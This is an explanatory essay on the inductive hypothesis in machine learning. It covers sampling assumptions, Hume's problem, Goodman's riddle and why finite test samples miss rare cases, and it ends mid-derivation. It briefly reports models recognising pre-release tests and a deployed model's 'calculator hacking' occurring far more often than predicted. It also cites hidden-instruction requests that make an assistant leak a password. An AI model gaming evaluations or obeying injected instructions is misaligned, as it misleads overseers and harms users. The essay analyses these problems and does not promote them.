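# The inductive hypothesis in machine learning and why no finite sample can verify it

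## What a learning system assumes about data it has not seen

Machine learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from emails that people have sorted, and a language model learns from a very large body of text. Because people then use these systems on new data, they need some reason to think that the new data will resemble the examples. The standard reason is an assumption, called the inductive hypothesis, that the data a system will process in use come from the same distribution (an assignment of probabilities to all possible observations) as the data its makers used to train and test it.

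Philosophers have argued over inferences from observed to unobserved cases since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century. Statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s, gave the problem a mathematical form. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), the theory was partly meant to answer the philosophical question of what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from data. The theory provides guarantees, but in its standard form they all assume the inductive hypothesis, which it does not prove.

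### From a test to ten million requests

Suppose a company tests an AI assistant on 10,000 written requests before releasing it, and graders mark 100 of the answers, or 1%, as unacceptable. In the months after release, users send the assistant 10 million requests. The test result alone does not imply that it will get about 1% of these wrong, or 100,000, although that is the natural estimate and may well be right.

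Training data are the examples from which the system learned. Test data are cases that the engineers set aside and kept out of training. Deployment data are the cases that arrive once the system is in use, so they do not yet exist when the company decides whether to release it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls the split between training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends. Engineers make this split because a program that merely stored its training examples and looked up the answers would score perfectly on those examples and could still be useless on anything else. Its training score would be no evidence of generalisation, which means performance on cases that were not in the training data.

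A thousand later requests for every test request is low by current standards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed language models' traffic at billions of queries a day.

### Samples, distributions and risk

A sample is a finite collection of observations, such as the 10,000 test requests. To reason about it, statisticians imagine a source that could have produced other observations instead, and they describe that source with a probability distribution. For a fair die, the distribution gives each face probability 1/6, and sixty recorded throws are a sample. For the assistant, the possible observations are all the requests anyone might send, nearly all of them with a tiny probability. Statisticians call this distribution the data-generating distribution and assume that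 both the observed and the future data come from it.

The usual assumption about sampling is that observations are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that they all come from the same distribution, and independent means that they do not affect one another, so knowing the first 9,999 requests would not change the probabilities for the last. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think independence is a safe assumption for images of handwritten digits from many different people, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick a few compounds to test in the laboratory.

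In symbols, let $x$ be a request, let $y$ be whatever a grader needs in order to judge an answer to it (a correct solution, say), and let $P$ be the data-generating distribution over pairs $(x, y)$. The sample is

$$(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n) \sim P \quad \text{i.i.d.},$$

with $n = 10{,}000$. The distribution covers pairs, and not requests alone, because $x$ does not always settle $y$. People who sort emails into spam and not spam sometimes make mistakes, for example, so the same email could carry either label.

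A predictor is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. The assistant is a predictor in this broad sense. A loss function $\ell$ attaches a cost to each output, and the simplest one gives 0 to an acceptable answer and 1 to a failure. The risk of the predictor is its expected loss under $P$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\,[\ell(x, y, f(x))].$$

With this loss, the risk is simply the probability that the assistant fails on a fresh request from $P$. What the engineers can actually compute is the average loss on their sample, the empirical risk. With $\ell_i$ for the loss on request number $i$, it is

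$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_n}{n} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.01.$$

The company wants to know the risk $R(f)$ but has only the average error on its sample, $\hat{R}(f)$. Nobody can calculate the risk directly, because that requires knowing $P$. If anyone did know $P$, there would be nothing to learn, since, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out, one could write down the best possible classifier by formula. The law of large numbers connects the two quantities. Sterkenburg (2023) explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that, for any one fixed predictor, the average error on an i.i.d. sample converges in probability to the risk as the sample grows. The law does not cover a predictor that engineers picked because it did well on that same sample, which is the mathematical reason for keeping test data out of training.

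### Three claims in one hypothesis

The inductive hypothesis sounds like a single assumption, but there are three claims in it. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, set out the standard presumption in much the same way before they attack it. For the assistant, the claims are:

1. Existence: there is a distribution $P$ behind the requests.
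2. Sampling: the 10,000 test requests are an i.i.d. sample from $P$.
3. Persistence: the 10 million later requests will come from the same $P$.

The sampling and persistence assumptions both depend on the existence assumption, but either can fail without the other. The engineers might take a perfect random sample of this year's requests, only for users to change their habits next year. Or users might keep their habits for a decade while the engineers test the system on puzzles they made up.

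The step from test score to trust uses these claims at different points. It begins with a count, 100 failures in 10,000, and the count needs none of them. It records what happened. (A language model can answer the same request differently on a second run, so a repeat of the identical test might give 96 or 105, but that too is a fact about these requests and this assistant.)

Next the engineers say that the assistant's failure rate is about 1%. This is a claim about requests of this kind in general, so it requires existence, so that there is a risk to estimate, and sampling, so that the observed requests are evidence about that risk. Miller (2024) is unusually open about these assumptions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asking the reader to suppose that the questions in a test came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. *New Report*, a February 2026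 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The distinction matters in practice because two models can differ significantly in one and not in the other.

Error bars rest on the same two claims. When each answer scores 0 or 1, the standard error of the average is

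$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{R}(1 - \hat{R})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.001,$$

or a tenth of a percentage point, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. This formula takes independence seriously. If the engineers had written a thousand requests and then made ten near-copies of each, the sample would carry much less information than its size suggests. The effect shows up in real tests. For DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error roughly tripled once he allowed for the grouping.

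Only then comes the forecast. The simplest version, in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), multiplies the number of later queries by the measured failure rate:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100{,}000.$$

The interval becomes 80,000 to 120,000. The paper's stated condition is that events are independent and operating conditions are fixed. Strictly, the expected number requires only fixed conditions, while independence affects how far the actual count is likely to stray from it. The assumption of fixed conditions is the persistence claim, and nothing in the arithmetic so far supports it. Jones and colleagues state this assumption as an equation, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$, before making any forecasts.

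The forecast depends heavily on that equation. Suppose 9,000 of the test requests were short and 1,000 were long, and the assistant failed on 45 of the short ones (0.5%) and 55 of the long ones (5.5%). If half of users' later requests are long, then 5 million short requests produce about 25,000 failures and 5 million long ones produce about 275,000. The total is 300,000, three times the forecast and far outside the interval, although the assistant is the same and the test was sound. Using a million test requests from $P$ would shrink the error bar tenfold, but the forecast would still be wrong by a factor of three. Error bars of this kind account only for random variation in sampling from $P$, not for the possibility that later requests come from a different distribution.

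For many real safety tests, the problem arises earlier, at the sampling claim. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations before release are weak evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use. They say that the prompts cover too few uses, that evaluators often choose them because they are likely to cause failures, and that models can often recognise them as tests. To make the sampling claim true, the team, from OpenAI, instead took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. This gave informative estimates, but one was far too low. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a misbehaviour that the team calls calculator hacking, and the rate in use was 35.2.

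The biggest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated setting and the live one, such as tools that behaved differently, and much less from changes in what users wrote. A "case" therefore has to include everything that affects the outcome, since two collections of requests can match word for word and still belong to different distributions.

People also make an inference of their own when they use a test result to predict how the assistant will perform in use. *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, by Spelda and Stritecky, distinguishes this inference from the model's generalisation from its training data, which the test measures. People infer that the places where they will use the model are sufficiently like the test, and on that basis they enter into what the paper calls an "a posteriori contract" with it. The classical theory assumes that training, test and deployment data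 all come from one $P$, but the forecast of 100,000 failures depends on the match between test and deployment data. A match between training and test data helps the assistant score well without making the score a fair guide to later use.

### Other ideas with similar names

The term "inductive hypothesis" has a different meaning in mathematics. To prove that $1 + 2 + \cdots + n = n(n+1)/2$ for every $n$, a mathematician checks the formula for $n = 1$ and then shows that if it holds for some number $k$, it also holds for $k + 1$. The assumption that it holds for $k$ is the inductive hypothesis, and the passage from $k$ to $k + 1$ is the inductive step. Despite its name, mathematical induction is a form of deduction. It proves the formula for every $n$ and leaves no assumption unproved. The assistant's engineers have no such step, because success on request 10,000 does not logically imply anything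 about request 10,001.

A closer relative is the "inductive learning hypothesis" in Mitchell's (1997) textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. It holds that a hypothesis that fits a large enough set of training examples well will also fit unobserved examples well. Mooney's lecture slides *Classification (Categorization)* repeat the statement and add the assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Most of the theory depends on that assumption, but it is not enough for learning. The program that only looks up stored answers fits its training data perfectly but may fail on new cases even when they come from the same distribution.

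The look-up program lacks inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Mitchell defines it as a minimal set of extra assumptions from which the learner's answers would follow logically. This bias is a property of the method, so engineers can change it by choosing another method. No choice of method can make the inductive hypothesis true, however, because it is a claim about the world.

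### Three questions

The sample does not identify the distribution it came from. It does not even determine the risk, which is a single number, since 100 failures would be unsurprising if the risk were 0.9% or 1.1%. $P$ contains far more information than the risk because it assigns a probability to every request that anyone could send, and the 10,000 observations include very few of them.

Evidence collected before a system's release may not show whether future data will share the same distribution. Höltgen and Williamson cite models that predict income from US census data and lose accuracy with each year after training. The company could bring its test closer to actual use by running a trial with real users before the full release, but as Jones and colleagues concede, such a trial does not address changes over time.

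Höltgen and Williamson accept the distribution as a useful idealisation for dice and roulette wheels, but deny that there is one to discover for data about people. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had gone further in the twentieth century, regarding the distribution as an abstraction even for coins. He replaced it with exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the observations does not matter. If he was right, the company's 1% does not estimate a hidden property of its users' requests, and one has to ask what it does estimate.

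## Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

The persistence claim, that later requests will come from the same distribution as the test requests, is a modern form of an assumption that David Hume examined in 1739. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume asked what reasoning takes people from things they have observed to things they have not. He answered that no reasoning does, and philosophers now call this the problem of induction. He gave a shorter version in 1748 in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of his first *Enquiry*. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a further problem, which remains even if we grant the assumption that Hume questioned.

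### Hume's argument

Hume's example is bread. Last week's bread nourished a person, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. They can see its colour and feel its texture but cannot perceive what makes it nourishing, so the expectation must come from experience of earlier loaves. Hume argues that if reason made the step from those loaves to the next one, it would rely on the principle that "instances, of which we have had no experience, must resemble those" already experienced. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this the Uniformity Principle. For the company with the AI assistant, the step is from 10,000 graded answers to 10 million ungraded ones, and the inductive hypothesis plays the role of the Uniformity Principle.

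Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning that might support induction. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry and arithmetic, reaches conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction. Probable reasoning deals with matters of fact and draws on experience.

Demonstration fails because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Hume asks his reader to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt, or trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Nobody expects these things, but anyone can clearly conceive of them, which for Hume shows that they are possible. Users could just as conceivably send the assistant short questions until Friday and only long legal contracts from Saturday.

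Experience cannot justify induction either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume calls this "evidently going in a circle". He also considers the reply that bread has a hidden power to nourish, which explains why past loaves nourished us and guarantees that future ones will. Past experience shows at most that those loaves had the power at that time. Concluding that similar-looking loaves still have it takes another inference from experience, which needs justifying in turn, and so on without end.

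Henderson lays the argument out as a series of premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. An inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes the Uniformity Principle.
2. Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
3. No demonstrative argument can establish the principle, because its denial is not a contradiction.
4. Every probable argument for the principle presupposes it, and an argument may not presuppose what it is meant to establish.
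5. Without an argument for the principle, the inference has no justification.

The conclusion is that inferences to unobserved cases have no justification. Some scholars doubt that Hume meant to go that far. Don Garrett and David Owen, for instance, read him as making the psychological claim that reasoning does not produce these inferences. Hume himself attributed them to custom. After seeing flame and heat together many times, people cannot help expecting heat when they see flame. He did not want anyone to stop learning from experience, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority.

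Hume also raised a puzzle about sample size. Nobody concludes from the taste of one egg that all similar eggs taste the same, yet people become confident after many uniform trials. He asked by what reasoning people could draw a conclusion from a hundred cases that they could not draw from one, if the hundred are all like the one. In statistics, the standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but this answers Hume only for people who already accept the i.i.d. assumption behind the formula.

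### Attempts to supply the missing argument

Immanuel Kant rejected the premise about demonstration. He held that reason alone can establish some truths whose denial is not a contradiction, because experience would be impossible without them. A more modest reply is that the conclusion need only be probable. Even if no proof can show that the next loaf will nourish, mathematics might show that it very likely will.

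The classic attempt is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened $k$ times in $n$ trials, the rule gives the probability that it will happen next time as

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

After 100 failures in 10,000 requests, the assistant's probability of failing on the next one would be 101/10,002, or about 1.01%. The derivation is sound, but it assumes that the requests are like independent draws from one urn with fixed contents, and that every failure rate was equally likely before the test. The urn assumption is the inductive hypothesis again. Henderson suggests that the calculation helps clarify what the Uniformity Principle could mean, rather than proving it.

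Donald Williams (in 1947) and David Stove (in 1986) tried to do without the assumption that all rates are equally likely. They started from the theorem that most large samples closely match the population they come from, and reasoned that a given large sample therefore very probably matches its population. Henderson reports Ian Hacking's objection that the theorem shows only that people who reason this way will usually be right, not that the conclusion is credible for each particular sample. Forecasts have an extra difficulty, because the population would have to include next year's requests. Defenders of the argument say that nobody needs to know that a sample is random, as long as they have no reason to think that the sampling favoured some members of the population. The company does have such a reason, since its engineers could not have drawn a request that nobody had yet sent.

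Other philosophers have defended the circular argument for induction. James Van Cleve and David Papineau distinguish an argument that lists its conclusion among its premises, which is worthless, from one that uses a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. "Induction has mostly worked, so it mostly works" is circular only in the second, milder way. But the same kind of argument can support an absurd rule such as counterinduction, which is to expect the opposite of what has usually happened. Counterinductive arguments have usually failed, so by their own rule they will usually succeed from now on. Papineau replies that the inductive argument is a check on whether people's beliefs fit together and was never supposed to convert sceptics. Similarly, a long record of held-out tests that correctly predicted later performance should encourage engineers who already trust track records, but it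 gives nobody else a reason to start trusting such records.

### Reichenbach's vindication

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that Hume had proved his point about both kinds of argument. But in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, he argued that we need not know induction will succeed to be justified in using it. He compared it to operating on a gravely ill man. If a physician says that an operation may not save the man, but that it can if anything can, then operating is justified although nobody knows that it will succeed.

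To make this precise, he took the aim of induction to be finding the limit of a frequency. Let $f_n$ be the proportion of failures among the assistant's first $n$ requests. The sequence has a limit $p$ if, for any margin $\varepsilon$ however small, there is some number $N$ such that

$$|f_n - p| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n \geq N.$$

The rule he recommended, which philosophers call the straight rule, is to estimate the limit by the frequency observed so far and revise the estimate as more cases come in. If there is a limit, then by the definition of a limit the estimate is within the margin from request $N$ onwards. If there is no limit, no method can find one. So the straight rule finds the limiting frequency if any method does, and the proof does not assume that nature is uniform.

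But infinitely many other rules have the same property, as Reichenbach pointed out. If $c_n$ is any sequence of corrections that tends to zero, then the rule that estimates the limit by $f_n + c_n$ also converges to the limit if there is one. For example, $c_n$ could be 0.49 until the billionth request and zero afterwards. After 100 failures in 10,000 requests, the straight rule would give 1% and the other rule 50%, although they agree in the long run. For any percentage, some rule of this kind gives that percentage after 10,000 requests. A guarantee about the limit therefore doesn't constrain the estimate at any finite stage. People also don't know how large $N$ is, or whether they have passed it.

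Reichenbach answered that the straight rule is simpler to use and carries the smallest risk, and that the choice matters little because all the rules eventually reach the same value. But the choice matters a great deal to a company that has to decide this month whether to release its assistant. Henderson reports that Wesley Salmon and Laurence BonJour made the same complaint, that people use induction in the short run. Even knowing the limit would help the company little, because any finite number of requests at the start can go wrong without changing the limit of an infinite sequence. For example, all 10 million requests in the forecast could fail and the limit could still be 1%.

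Reichenbach also compared the inductive reasoner to a man who casts his net in an unexplored part of the sea because he will certainly catch nothing if he does not try. Marc Lange objects that this assumes trying can do no harm. If a company relies on a forecast to release a system and the system harms people, the result is worse in that respect than if the company had not released it.

Later work has required more of a method than eventual success. Formal learning theory, which studies when and how methods reach the truth, adds goals such as reaching it quickly and with few changes of mind. Meta-induction weights competing prediction methods by their track records. Daniel Steel, in a manuscript listed on PhilPapers, uses this sort of means-ends reasoning against Hume's division of arguments. He suggests that the principle of induction is a norm, and so neither a truth of reason nor a matter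 of fact. Henderson notes that Colin Howson has disputed Steel's claim that formal learning theory solves the problem of induction. She adds that the theory gives reasons for following a method but does not guarantee that the method's results are close to the truth at any given stage.

### Popper's denial that science needs induction

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument but denied that it threatens science. As Henderson describes his view, scientists propose bold conjectures rather than extrapolating from observations. They deduce predictions from these conjectures and try to show that the predictions are false. If a prediction fails, it follows deductively that the conjecture is false, so Hume's problem does not apply to this inference.

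This works well enough for rejecting claims. If the company conjectures that its assistant never reveals a password, a single leak refutes the conjecture. Suppose instead that 10,000 requests produce no leak. That result is consistent with the conjecture, but also with the conjecture that the assistant will leak a password on every request after the 20,000th. Deduction gives no reason to prefer either, yet the company must prefer one to decide whether to release the assistant. Popper said that tests can "corroborate" one hypothesis better than another, but if corroboration is a reason to rely on the hypothesis in future, then he is relying on induction. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, considers Popper's attempt a failure and credits Salmon with showing that a science that kept strictly to Popper's rules could not make predictions.

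### Norton's local facts

The philosopher of science John Norton rejects Hume's first premise. His "material theory of induction" denies that all inductive inferences rely on one general principle or rule. In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, Norton (2013) argues that facts justify each inference, and that Hume's problem cannot be set up without a universal rule to justify.

The theory explains why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion while thousands are sometimes too few, a question that puzzled John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a metal can state it for all such samples, because of what chemists know about elements. Someone who has been under forty on thirty-nine birthdays has no reason to expect to be under forty on the next. Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha have made a similar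 criticism of Hume's logic. Every induction presupposes something about the world, but it does not follow that all inductions presuppose the same thing, just as it does not follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother.

This is useful advice for the company. Its engineers can find out whether the same customers have renewed their contracts and whether the software around the assistant will stay as it is, instead of wondering whether nature is uniform. But they rely on further inductions to know that those facts will hold, and those inductions need further facts. Norton concedes in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) that there is "something like a regress" here.

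Norton's fuller reply, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, is that the regress is harmless. He argues that scientific claims draw their support from an entangled network, in which results in one field support results in another, rather than from ever more general principles. Scientists can adopt a hypothesis provisionally and find evidence for it later. Where the support is circular, Norton says, critics have to show that the particular circle does harm, by producing a contradiction or leaving the matter undetermined, and scientists routinely repair such cases. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, describes a simpler view, on which the regress ends because facts, unlike beliefs, are not the kind of thing that needs justification. That may be so, but engineers have to act on their beliefs about the facts, and those beliefs can be wrong.

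Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle, while Sober thinks it leads to much the same scepticism. Norton describes well how scientists support one claim with others, and he gives good reason to examine particular facts. His account helps less with doubt about all the supporting facts at once, because the evidence that any of them will hold in the future also comes from the past.

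### Goodman's grue

The birthday example also shows how vague the Uniformity Principle is. The future resembles the past in some respects and differs from it in others. Goodman made this into a precise problem with an invented word. Fix some future time $t$. An object is grue if

- someone observes it before $t$ and it is green, or
- nobody observes it before $t$ and it is blue.

An object does not have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examines today is grue, and so is a blue one that stays in the ground until after $t$.

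Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far is green. Since all these observations took place before $t$, every one of those emeralds is also grue. The usual inference from "all observed emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are green" works equally well with "grue" and gives "all emeralds are grue". The same observations support both conclusions, but for an emerald first examined after $t$, the first predicts green and the second predicts blue.

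Goodman argued that "grue" is not defective just because its definition mentions a time. He defined a partner, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before $t$ and bleen otherwise", and could object to "green" on the same grounds. Whether green is still the simpler hypothesis in some deeper sense is a separate dispute. Goodman thought that people rightly project "green" because they have so often projected it before. That describes human practice accurately, but it relies on the history of language rather than on anything about emeralds.

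Even if we could answer Hume's question of whether observed patterns will continue, we would still face Goodman's question of which patterns to expect to continue. Suppose we knew for certain that unobserved emeralds resemble observed ones. A person who expects green emeralds and a person who expects grue ones could both take this as confirming their prediction, since each expects unobserved emeralds to match the observed ones in the respect they have in mind.

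### Two classifiers and a date

The riddle carries over directly to machine learning. Let $f$ be a spam filter that gives each email $x$ the label 1 for spam or 0 for not spam, and let $s$ be the time at which the email arrives. Choose a time $t$, say the first moment of 2030, and define a second filter:

$$g(x, s) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s < t, \\ 1 - f(x) & \text{if } s \geq t. \end{cases}$$

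The two filters give the same label to every email that arrives before 2030, so their error rates are equal on the training set and on any held-out test the engineers run before then, whatever its size. From 2030 they disagree about every email. If $f$ still has an error rate of 1%, $g$ has one of 99%. If the correct labels reverse in 2030, $f$ has the 99% rate and $g$ the 1% rate.

Every choice of $t$ gives a filter like $g$, and the same construction works without time. A filter could reverse its labels for emails in a language missing from the sample, or for emails longer than any in it. Only inductive bias can explain why a learning method returns $f$ and not one of these rivals.

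### One problem or two

In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti connects both problems to a single inductive strategy with two components. The first is the assumption that the world will not change drastically. The second is what Ratti calls canons of inductive inference, which are anything that narrows the range of acceptable hypotheses. Learning needs these canons because past and future can be alike in indefinitely many ways. They include inductive bias in the technical sense and everyday choices about how to prepare data or measure performance.

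Ratti draws on Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, who consider a learner that picks the classification rule with the fewest errors on past cases. If the learner may pick from all possible rules, many will have similar error rates but classify new cases differently. The data can therefore guide the learner only if the rules are restricted in some way. Most ethical criticism of machine learning has been about such restrictions. Ratti thinks the assumption of uniformity deserves criticism too, because a system that predicts people's behaviour from the past can erode their agency.

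Lauc (2020), in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction*, separates the problems more sharply. Like most philosophers, Lauc treats Goodman's riddle as distinct from Hume's problem, and argues that the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern learning without any assumptions about the target, formalize the riddle in particular. If so, learning theorists have been studying which pattern to project, and their results do not resolve Hume's problem.

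An essay in the journal Glass Bead argues that Hume treated three problems as one: how reliable records of the past are, how far evidence can confirm general laws, and whether a purely inductive system could give a complete account of the world and of itself. The essay also rejects a popular solution, equating intelligence with prediction and prediction with compressing data into the shortest description, on the grounds that it keeps the old difficulties and adds new ones, such as arbitrariness. Ratti is less pessimistic and regards suitably restricted induction as ordinary scientific practice.

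The spam filters show why the two problems are hard to separate. Suppose that $g$ is right and the labels do reverse in 2030. If the engineers describe each email by its text alone, they will say that the distribution changed, since the same texts now have the opposite labels. Hume said no argument could rule out this kind of change. If they also include the arrival time, the relation between emails and labels never changed, and their mistake was choosing $f$ over $g$, which is Goodman's problem. But with arrival times included, the inductive hypothesis is false for every system ever released, because all the test emails arrived before the release and all the later ones after it. To assert the hypothesis, the engineers must already have decided that the date is irrelevant, and they cannot check this using emails that arrive before 2030.

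## Why many distributions fit any finite sample

Suppose the inductive hypothesis is true, so that every request that reaches the company's assistant, before or after its release, is an independent draw from one distribution $P$. Hume's doubt about the future then no longer applies, but the engineers still have to infer $P$ from 10,000 draws, and many distributions fit those draws. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses. How much it matters depends on how far apart the distributions are and on what the engineers want to know about $P$.

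### A distribution made to order

Choose any request $x^*$ that is not in the sample, and any probability $q$ below 1. It is easy to write down a distribution that could have produced the sample and that gives $x^*$ probability $q$:

$$P_q = (1-q)\,\hat{P}_n + q\,\delta_{x^*}.$$

Here $\hat{P}_n$ is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ observed requests probability $1/n$, and $\delta_{x^*}$ is the distribution that produces $x^*$ every time. Under $P_q$, the user sends $x^*$ with probability $q$ and otherwise repeats a request picked at random from the sample. If $q = 0.5$, about half of all later requests will be $x^*$, which nobody sent during the test. The sample does not contradict this, because $P_{0.5}$ can produce 10,000 requests in a row without $x^*$.

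However, the probability that all $n$ draws miss $x^*$ is $(1-q)^n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, this is less than $10^{-3000}$ when $q = 0.5$ and about 1 in 22,000 when $q = 0.001$. So although the sample is logically compatible with a large value of $q$, it is strong evidence against one. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out any $q$ above about $3/n$, or 0.03%.

That cap holds for any request, or kind of request, that the engineers name before they see the sample, but not for "everything that is not in the sample". If all 10,000 requests are different, the requests that nobody has sent yet may together have nearly all the probability.

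Choosing the distribution that makes the sample most probable does not solve the problem either. That distribution is $\hat{P}_n$, and if it were the true one, users would send only requests that were in the test.

### Rare cases that a sample misses

Small probabilities are more troublesome than large ones. Let $R$ be a distribution over requests of some dangerous kind, say requests with hidden instructions that make the assistant reveal a password. Mix a little of it into $P$:

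$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon R.$$

Each request from $Q$ comes from $R$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and from $P$ otherwise, so a sample of size $n$ contains nothing from $R$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For 10,000 test requests and 10 million later ones, the numbers are:

| Share of requests from $R$ | Chance that the test includes none | Expected number in later use |
|---|---|---|
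| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 10 |

If 1 in 100,000 requests is dangerous, the test will probably include none, while later use will almost certainly include dozens. The requests come from the same unchanged source in both cases, but the later sample is a thousand times larger.

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Devroye and Gyorfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, also describe it as the fraction of a sample from one distribution that one would have to alter to turn it into a sample from the other. For $P$ and $Q$ this fraction is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, one would have to alter, on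 average, at most a tenth of a request in the test and 100 requests in later use.

A cleverer test cannot get round this. Let $\varphi$ be any rule that takes the 10,000 requests and decides whether to raise an alarm, and write $\Pr_P$ and $\Pr_Q$ for probabilities when the sample comes from $P$ or from $Q$. A sample from $Q$ that happens to contain nothing from $R$ is just like a sample from $P$, so the rule raises an alarm on it exactly as often. On the other samples it can at best raise an alarm every time. Therefore

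$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{alarm}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{alarm}) + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the engineers accept a false alarm 5% of the time, the right-hand side is $0.905 \times 0.05 + 0.095$, or about 0.14. Any such rule would miss at least 86% of the dangerous requests, even if its designer knew both $P$ and $R$ exactly.

This is a case of a general limit. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions of the data (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026, *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*). For samples of size $n$, this distance is at most $n$ times the distance between single observations (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Here that is at most 0.1, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. By comparison, a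 rule that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has error rates of 5% and 95%, which add up to 1.

In practice, the engineers would not know $\varepsilon$. They would be testing the hypothesis that dangerous requests never occur against the hypothesis that they occur with some positive probability, however small. Each hypothesis corresponds to a set of distributions. Larsson and colleagues call a test between two such sets nontrivial if its worst-case error rates add up to less than 1. In 1955, Charles Kraft published a condition for such a test to exist, crediting it to Lucien Le Cam, and Larsson and colleagues extended it to arbitrary sets. Roughly, mixtures from one set must be at least some fixed positive distance from mixtures from the other. Here the distance can be arbitrarily small because $\varepsilon$ can be, so no nontrivial test exists.

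A large enough sample can expose any particular $Q$. With a million test requests, the chance of missing a component of 1 in 100,000 falls to about 1 in 22,000. But a component of 1 in 10 million would then be as likely to be missed as the larger one was before. The engineers have one sample of a fixed size, and for any fixed size there is some $Q$ that can easily go undetected.

### Averages without a limit on size

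Whether such a small difference matters depends on its consequences. If every failure counts the same, 100 more than the expected 100,000 matter little. Suppose instead that an ordinary failure costs the company one dollar and a leaked password costs 10 million dollars. Under $P$, the average cost of a request is one cent. Under $Q$, it is about 100 dollars, and the expected bill for 10 million requests rises from 100,000 dollars to about a billion. In nine tests out of ten, the sample would show no sign of the difference.

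Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, turned this observation into a theorem. It covers any family of distributions over the real numbers that satisfies three conditions:

1. Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family.
3. A mixture of two distributions in the family is also in the family.

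The set of all distributions with finite variance is one such family. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* presents the theorem that if a test of the hypothesis "the mean is 0" has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% across the whole family, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any other mean. This holds at every sample size, whether the true mean is 0.1 or a million. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates the result for sequential sampling, where being able to decide after each observation whether to collect another does not help the statistician detect a nonzero mean.

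The proof for confidence intervals uses the same kind of mixture as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short version. Suppose a method produces intervals that contain the true mean with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution. Let $P$ have mean $\mu$, and take any larger number $y$. Now choose an enormous value $y'$ and let

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_{y'}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{y-\mu}{y'-\mu}.$$

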